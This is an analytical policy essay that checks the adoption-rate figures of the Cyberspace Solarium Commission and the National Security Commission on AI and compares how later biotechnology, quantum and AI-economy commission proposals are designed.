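No combination of the 2025 categories adds up to three-quarters. Of the 82 recommendations, 29 (35.4 percent) were fully implemented. Adding the 28 that were nearing implementation or partly implemented brings the total to 57 (69.5 percent), and adding the 14 on track brings it to 71 (86.6 percent). The memo's figure probably came from an earlier assessment. In 2024, the first two categories together covered 79 percent of the original list, which someone could have rounded to three-quarters before dropping the words "or nearing implementation".

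The 2025 assessment contains a related error. According to its text, more than three-quarters of the 116 recommendations are in the top two categories, but its chart shows 79, or 68 percent. The three-quarters figure, too, may be left over from an earlier edition.

The same fraction caused confusion in 2021, when it included proposals that were only on track. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Solarium Chairs Announce Progress Report of Commission Agenda for 2021* (2021) and The Record's *Cyberspace Solarium update finds much work to be done* both made this clear. But The Hill's *Report finds US government has made progress on cybersecurity, more work remains* (2021) reported that around three-quarters had been implemented, when the actual number was 18 out of 82.

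### How many recommendations entered the FY2021 NDAA

Published counts for the Solarium Commission's most successful bill range from 22 to 26. Most of the difference comes from how people count the list the commission released in December 2020, which has 26 items. One item only extended the commission's own life, and leaving it out gives 25, the number The Record used. Several of the 25 items serve the same recommendation, and merging the duplicates leaves 22 distinct recommendations. The foundation's 2025 memo also gives 22, but calls them "provisions". Counting sections of the law would give 32, because one item on workforce training covers seven sections.

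Twenty-two recommendations would be 27 percent of the original 82. But in August 2021 the commission rated only 18 as fully implemented, including any that the government had carried out by other means. By that count, at least four of the 22 recommendations whose inclusion the commission had celebrated were not fully implemented.

The contents of the list help to explain this. Fifteen of the 26 items ordered a study, review, plan or strategy. For example, the commission wanted a federally funded center to develop certifications for cyber insurance, but Congress instead asked the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency, to study the insurance market. In 2024 Ma and Montgomery complained that Congress and the Biden administration had done little on the subject. Four recommendations on the December 2020 list reappeared among their ten unfinished priorities: the insurance center, continuity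 of the economy, the integrated cyber center at CISA and the role of the National Guard.

### The AI Commission's record

Some of the AI Commission's advice became law. The FY2021 NDAA put the Pentagon's AI center under the deputy secretary of defense and set up the task force on a national research resource, both of which the commission had sought. The FY2020 NDAA is less useful as evidence because Congress passed it only weeks after the commission's interim report and used it to give the commission more time.

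Some accounts say the FY2021 NDAA included 19 of the commission's recommendations, but it's unclear who first counted them or whether a study counted as adoption. There is also no obvious denominator. The commission's second and third batches contained 101 recommendations in total, which would make the adoption rate 19 percent. But both batches came too late for much of that year's bill, and the calculation leaves out the first batch, which was best timed to influence it. The final report of March 2021 then combined earlier advice with new proposals. The adoption rate could look high or low depending on which of these documents supplies the denominator.

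Another claim, that the commission's advice entered "over 190 laws" in 2021, can't be right as worded. The NDAA for fiscal year 2022, which President Joe Biden signed on December 27, 2021, was only the 81st public law of a Congress that had convened that January. The number may refer to individual provisions or recommendations, but readers can't tell without a list.

Later laws make it harder still to assign credit. The commission urged the government to subsidize domestic chip manufacturing, and Congress provided the money in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. But chip companies and many legislators had also wanted the subsidies, and Congress had authorized them before the commission's final report appeared. A tally could fairly count this recommendation as implemented, but that would be weak evidence of the commission's influence.

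The AI Commission also has a successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded in 2021 and Yll Bajraktari runs. It has concentrated on new proposals for technological competition with China and does not appear to keep an annual scorecard like CSC 2.0's. Congress required the Pentagon to report on the AI Commission's recommendations for the Defense Department, but even complete reports would omit advice to other departments, the White House and Congress. The AI Commission therefore has no comparable adoption rate, but this is not evidence that its advice was adopted less often.

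### A baseline from other commissions

The foundation's memo compares the Solarium Commission with 51 national security commissions studied by Jordan Tama, a foreign policy scholar. Tama found that commissions the executive branch created in response to a crisis were the most successful, with about half of their recommendations implemented on average. Commissions created without a crisis generally had about 31 percent "fully adopted", in the memo's words.

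By that standard, the Solarium Commission should have done poorly, because Congress created it, no single crisis prompted it, and its subject was broad. As of September 2022, the government had fully implemented 30.5 percent of its recommendations, almost exactly the 31 percent average for a commission without a crisis. The memo presents the commission's record as exceptional because the government had "implemented or partially implemented" 58 percent of its recommendations within about two years, but the 31 percent average excludes partial adoption.

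The commission's adoption rate rose to 47.6 percent in 2024, close to the average for executive commissions formed after a crisis, then fell back to 35.4 percent. These comparisons are loose because the memo does not give the date at which Tama stopped counting or his rules for partial adoption. The date matters because a commission assessed after four years has had more time to get its recommendations adopted than one assessed after two.

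It's also debatable whether the Solarium Commission still belonged in the group of commissions without a crisis. Its report was followed by the SolarWinds breach of federal networks in 2020 and the ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021. MeriTalk reported that Robert Morgus, another of the commission's senior directors, said at the August 2021 webinar that the growing number and severity of attacks had made it "more of an urgent or crisis commission". If he was right, the attacks explain some of the success that the commission's veterans attribute to its design.

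### Did the design produce the results?

The best evidence for the Solarium Commission's design is how quickly Congress acted. Nine months after the commission's report, the FY2021 NDAA included 22 of its recommendations. Legislators on the commission offered amendments, and its staff supplied the text. But the bill also contained more than 50 other cyber provisions that congressional staff had developed, according to the commission's announcement. Congress was already keen to legislate on cybersecurity, and some of the Solarium proposals might have passed without a commission.

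The burden a proposal would impose also explains some of the pattern. Congress readily ordered studies and plans, which cost little and offend few people. It was much slower to adopt proposals that would burden companies, such as making manufacturers liable for insecure products or setting minimum security requirements for the most important infrastructure operators. Both were still on the 2024 list of priorities. Two commissions could therefore work equally well and have very different adoption rates because one proposed harder changes, and a commission could raise its rate by recommending more reports.

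The memo names the lack of partisan division as an advantage beyond the commission's control. Later events support this. The commission had recommended public education to help people recognize foreign disinformation, a subject the parties later disagreed on. In May 2025, President Trump ended $2.75 billion in digital equity programs that Ma and Montgomery had considered helpful to that goal, and the administration closed federal offices that tracked foreign influence campaigns. The report's introduction, signed by Senator Angus King and Montgomery, called for "reestablishing bipartisan consensus" on cybersecurity. The parties had few settled positions on AI in 2020 either, so this advantage was probably not unique to the Solarium Commission.

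The pandemic's disruption of lobbying cannot explain the difference in adoption between the two commissions either, because the AI Commission also had draft text ready for the FY2021 NDAA. The disruption may have raised adoption for both, and a future commission with the same design should not expect similar help.

The change of administration matters most for the later figures. The Solarium Commission wrote a transition book for the incoming Biden team in January 2021. The number of fully implemented recommendations then rose from 18 at the first assessment in August 2021 to a peak of 39 in 2024, and most of that increase came after the commission had closed. Biden's officials issued the necessary strategies and directives, sometimes using methods the commission had not proposed. Pressure from CSC 2.0 probably doesn't explain the rise by itself, because the number fell in 2025 while that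 pressure continued. By 2025, King was the only one of the four original legislators still in Congress.

A better test of the drafting method would compare the recommendations that came with bill text to those that did not. CSC 2.0's ratings would allow a rough comparison, but the staff mostly wrote bills for proposals that needed an act of Congress, while a president could carry out many of the others alone. Because the two groups faced different obstacles, a gap between their adoption rates would not isolate the effect of the drafts.

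## What later technology and AI commissions copied

Since 2021, legislators have created or proposed commissions on biotechnology, quantum technology and the economic effects of AI. Some closely resemble the Solarium Commission, but resemblance alone is weak evidence of copying, because Congress has used the same design features for decades. The Aspin-Brown Commission, which reviewed the US intelligence agencies after the Cold War and reported in 1996, included two senators and two representatives alongside members from outside Congress.

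A fairer test of the Solarium Commission's influence is whether a sponsor acknowledges it or the later statute repeats a feature that set the commission apart. Seats for legislators are too common to count as evidence on their own. The full membership formula is more distinctive. Each of the four party leaders in Congress picks one sitting legislator and one or two outsiders, and four senior executive officials join them. Drafting bills isn't evidence of the Solarium Commission's influence in particular, because the AI Commission did it too.

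| | Biotechnology commission | Quantum commission | Economy of the Future Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law since December 2021 | Proposed in May 2025 | Proposed in March 2026 |
| Branch | Legislative | Legislative | Legislative |
| Members | 12 | 12 | 14, of whom ten vote |
| Seats reserved for legislators | Four | Four | Four |
| Seats for executive officials | None | None | Four, nonvoting |
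| Who appoints | Leaders of the two Armed Services committees fill eight seats, party leaders four | Leaders of the Senate Commerce and House Science committees fill eight seats, party leaders four | Party leaders fill ten seats; four officials serve because of their posts |
| FACA and FOIA | Operates as a "legislative advisory committee" | Operates as a "legislative advisory committee" | Exempt from both |
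| Duty to draft bill text | None | None | None |

### The biotechnology commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) in the NDAA for fiscal year 2022, less than three months after the AI Commission closed. The new commission took its name and parts of its mandate from the AI Commission. *Sec. 1091. National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* directs the commission to consider the "methods, means, and investments necessary to advance and secure" biotechnology, which is the AI Commission's instruction with a few words added. Both laws also list military risks, ethics and data sharing among the topics to cover.

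The biotechnology commission's appointment rules combined those of its two predecessors. The chairs and ranking members of the Armed Services committees chose eight of the 12 members, much as committee leaders had chosen most of the AI Commission's. But each had to choose one sitting member of their own chamber and one person from outside Congress, which is closer to the Solarium Commission's rule. The party leaders added one member each. Serving executive officials could not join, because everyone from outside Congress had to come from "private civilian life". The Pentagon supplied a liaison officer instead, so the commission did without the senior officials whose early involvement the Solarium veterans valued. The seats reserved for members of Congress may have been copied from the Solarium Commission, which had won its biggest victories a year earlier, but they are weak evidence of copying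 on their own.

Congress also addressed some of the earlier commissions' problems. It placed this commission in the legislative branch, which avoided both Trump's objection to the AI Commission and a repeat of the EPIC lawsuit. Any leader who missed the 45-day deadline for an appointment lost the right to make it. The commission could stay open for 18 months after its final report, compared with seven for the AI Commission, so it would close in October 2026 unless Congress extended it.

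The biotechnology commission (NSCEB) began proposing legislation before its final report. Its announcement, *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024), traces new Pentagon authorities and requirements to proposals it had made that May. This early start was closer to the AI Commission's batches of proposals than to the Solarium Commission's single package. The final report, originally due in January 2024, came out in April 2025 with 49 recommendations under six headings, according to a press release on the site Capitol Releases.

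The first recommendation in NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) was to create a National Biotechnology Coordination Office. A bill to create the office was evidently drafted before the report appeared, since the commission's four legislators introduced it in both chambers the next day, as The National Law Review reported.

The biotechnology bill is a useful test of the claim that legislators on a commission can carry its proposals into law. It would create an office in the Executive Office of the President, where the National Cyber Director also sits. Congress created the cyber director less than ten months after the Solarium Commission proposed it. A year after the biotechnology bill was introduced, The Lobby's *National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025* showed that the Senate version had got only as far as a committee hearing, on March 19, 2026. That version had gone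 to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which has no bill of its own that passes every year. Three of the Solarium Commission's four legislators sat on the committees that wrote the NDAA, which passes every year, and those committee seats may have mattered more than their being legislators.

The commission's smaller proposals did better. As of August 1, 2026, some 16 months after the report, NSCEB (2026) counted 26 enacted provisions that reflected 25 of its 49 recommendations, or about half, "either in full or in part". At a similar point after its own report, the Solarium Commission had 29 of its 82 recommendations, or 35 percent, in its top two categories. The biotechnology commission's lead may come from generous counting. The commission counts its own results, a provision needs to reflect only part of a recommendation, and it's unclear whether the total includes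 provisions that Congress passed before the final report.

Most of the enacted provisions predate 2026. NSCEB (2026) counted 21 as of January 1, shortly after Congress had passed another NDAA. AAU's *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*, a list for research universities, describes a section of that act that calls for a report to Congress on biotechnology and proposals to improve the Pentagon's strategy. Congress had treated many Solarium proposals the same way.

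### The quantum commission

The proposed quantum commission copies the biotechnology commission almost word for word. Senators Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee) and Ben Ray Luján (D-New Mexico) introduced the *Quantum Leadership in Emerging Applications and Policy Act of 2025* (S. 1746), which would create the Commission on American Quantum Information Science and Technology Dominance. The bill has the same 12 seats, the same lapsing appointments and the same instruction about "methods, means, and investments", but it replaces the Pentagon with the Commerce Department and the Armed Services committees with civilian ones.

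The copying left a mistake in the Senate text, which lets the chairman of the House "Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation" help choose the commission's chair. The House has no such committee. According to CongressDocket's summary, the House version, H.R. 5712, gives that role to the chair of the Science Committee.

Supporters also tried to create a quantum computing commission through the defense bill. In June 2026, the U.S. House (2026) published an amendment from Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, that proposed one with a similar list of topics. The amendment does not appear among those that reached the House floor. But the House adopted another amendment for an Army program on quantum technology, so the subject was not the obstacle.

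### The Economy of the Future Commission

The AI commission that Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds proposed meets both parts of the test. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, likened it to the Solarium Commission on March 11, 2026, shortly before proposing it, according to *Senators Propose Federal AI Commission Days After Anthropic Ban* (Rundle, 2026). Rounds, his co-sponsor, is the South Dakota Republican whom the Solarium co-chairs had thanked for getting the cyber director position into law.

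The U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026) closely follows the Solarium formula. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would each appoint three members, and the two minority leaders would each appoint two. Each leader would choose exactly one sitting legislator, so the commission would have four legislators and six outsiders, plus the deputy secretaries of education, labor, commerce and the treasury. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* described all ten appointees as members of Congress, but the bill's text and the summary from Warner's office both contradict this.

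The co-chairs would be two legislators from different chambers and different major parties. Read literally, that rule would have excluded Angus King, who is an independent. The commission could subpoena witnesses and would have to finish within 13 months.

Warner and Rounds's bill would make the four officials on its commission nonvoting from the start, whereas the Solarium Commission's four abstained on legal advice. It would also require the secretaries of the same four departments to each send Congress an assessment of the final report within 60 days. The bill appropriates $5.25 million, while the Solarium law only authorized money.

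Another clause forbids leaders to appoint anyone with "any personal or financial interest" in the commission's duties. If enforced strictly, this rule would have kept Eric Schmidt and the cloud executives off the AI Commission. It might also exclude most people who know the subject, because the duties cover taxation, schools, research funding, energy and access to computing power. A university researcher who wants cheaper computing, for example, has an interest in the result. Requiring members to disclose their holdings publicly would be easier to apply than this ban, but the bill doesn't do so.

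The commission would owe Congress "consensus legislative recommendations", but the sponsors did not require it to write them as bills, one of the practices that the Solarium veterans credit for their success. Its staff could still do so, as the Solarium staff did.

The breadth of the subject may be a bigger problem than the missing duty. Most of the Solarium Commission's early successes went through one annual bill, which its members on the Armed Services committees already helped to write. The Economy of the Future Commission would advise on unemployment insurance, taxes, education and manufacturing, which belong to different committees. The bill to create it lists six relevant committees in each chamber and asks leaders to try to represent them all. They could hardly do so with two seats for senators and two for representatives, especially in the House, where members of the tax and spending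 committees seldom sit on others.

The first deadline also looks unrealistic. Within seven months of enactment, the commission would have to estimate how AI will change employment over five and ten years in each of the roughly one thousand industries with a six-digit code in the government's classification. It could take two of those months just to hold its first meeting. The commission would, at least, have to state how confident it is in the estimates.

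The commission proposed by Warner and Rounds also would not cover the military AI dispute that was in the news when they announced it. Days earlier, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, an AI company that refused to remove limits on military use of its technology. Both senators spoke on the day of the announcement about the fundamental questions AI systems raise, and Rounds mentioned autonomous weapons. But the commission's listed duties are economic, and the one on robotics expressly excludes the Defense Department.

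FedScoop listed Google, IBM, several think tanks and five universities in Warner's state among the supporters. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 8345, in April, MeriTalk reported. The U.S. Senate referred its version to the Commerce Committee, and in June PolicyRisk's tracker page *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* still listed it only as introduced.

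### A duty to draft, and a less reliable defense bill

In June 2026, Representative Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, proposed an amendment to the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 that would have created a standing commission on emerging science and technology. The amendment would have required the commission to include proposed statutory language with every legislative recommendation, which the Solarium and AI commissions had done voluntarily.

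A standing body would also avoid closing while much of its advice was still pending, as both commissions did. But it would lack the fixed deadline that pushes members to agree. A drafting duty has limits too, since a commission can comply with a page of vague text, and even the Solarium staff's detailed resolutions did not lead to new cybersecurity committees.

Houlahan's amendment apparently did not get a vote on the House floor. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists more than 300 floor amendments, but not hers or any other for a commission on AI or emerging technology, though the list skips number 43. After the House floor stage, only the Senate or the negotiators of the final text could add such a commission.

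The NDAA itself was in unusual difficulty. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in mid-July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own on July 22 by only 216 votes to 212, under a rule that tied it to a disputed bill on voter identification (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). The Solarium, AI and biotechnology commissions all began as NDAA provisions, and Congress enacted much of their advice the same way. A narrow party-line fight over the bill leaves less room for extra provisions that both parties like, which is a risk for any commission designed around the NDAA.

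### Proposals that follow other models

The National AI Commission Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo introduced in June 2023, departed from the Solarium formula. It would have created a commission of 20 members, half chosen by each party, to recommend how the government should regulate AI. The sponsors wanted experts from computing, industry, labor, civil society and government. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

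In October 2026, Zoë Baird, a former senior counselor to the secretary of commerce, called for another commission in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026). Her precedents are the Aspin-Brown Commission and the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001. She wants the leaders of the relevant congressional committees to serve alongside former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. This resembles the Solarium Commission's mix of members, except that she would seat former officials instead of serving ones. She doesn't mention the Solarium Commission, and her proposal shows that someone could arrive at a mixed commission without copying it.

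Baird wants the commission to answer four questions: what the federal government should do and what capacity it needs, what developers and deployers must be accountable for, how companies and governments should share information about risks, and which international agreements are most urgent, including with China. These questions concern regulation and catastrophic risk, which the Economy of the Future bill mostly does not address.

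### Should the openness laws apply?

The Economy of the Future bill explicitly exempts the commission from FACA and FOIA. Since it also places the commission in the legislative branch, the exemptions mainly remove doubt, which could save months of litigation. They might also encourage the kind of frank bargaining that the Solarium Commission depended on. A senator can't easily suggest a tax increase in an open meeting, and a deputy secretary who disagrees with the White House has even more reason to keep quiet.

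But the case for secrecy is weaker here than it was for the Solarium Commission, which dealt with military operations and hostile governments. Job losses, school policy and unemployment insurance are mostly not secret, and the people affected have a fair claim to know who argued for what, especially since companies that sell AI would want to influence the advice. The AI Commission's experience also suggests that openness would not cripple such a body. After it lost in court, it worked more openly and still delivered its final report on time under the revised schedule.

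Congress could protect the bargaining by letting members deliberate in private, while still requiring them to publish their financial interests, the submissions they receive from outside groups and, before the final vote, a draft of the recommendations. The bill requires none of these disclosures, although it does make the interim report public.

### Would a new commission delay legislation?

Baird argues that a commission is needed because Congress is unprepared and far from agreement with the president, while the leaders of AI companies are asking for regulation. She says legislators, experts and companies need somewhere to work through the options, and she would give them six months to produce a first report.

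One objection to commissions is that they are slow and that creating one gives legislators an excuse to wait. Their record supports the first point. The Solarium Commission reported 19 months after Congress created it, and the biotechnology commission took more than three years. In July 2026, the House was still considering changes to the deadline of the Afghanistan War Commission, which Congress had created in the same law as the biotechnology commission. AI changes faster than any of these subjects, so even a 13-month study could describe systems that companies have already replaced.

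Baird's example of speed partly supports the objection. After the 2001 attacks, the Markle Foundation, which she then led, convened a task force that produced, within six months, a plan for sharing intelligence. Agencies began to adopt it while the official commission was still working. But the task force was private, so it needed no act of Congress or appointments by party leaders.

Whether a commission delays anything also depends on what Congress would do without one. If a bill already had the votes to pass, waiting for a report would hold it up. Baird describes a Congress that has no consensus yet, and in that case a commission could save time later by having text ready when consensus forms. She also wants some steps taken immediately, including independent reviewers embedded in AI companies and government safety reviews. If Congress takes those steps, they answer much of the objection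 about delay. A commission can also shorten the wait by sending Congress draft text early, as the AI Commission did a year before its final report.
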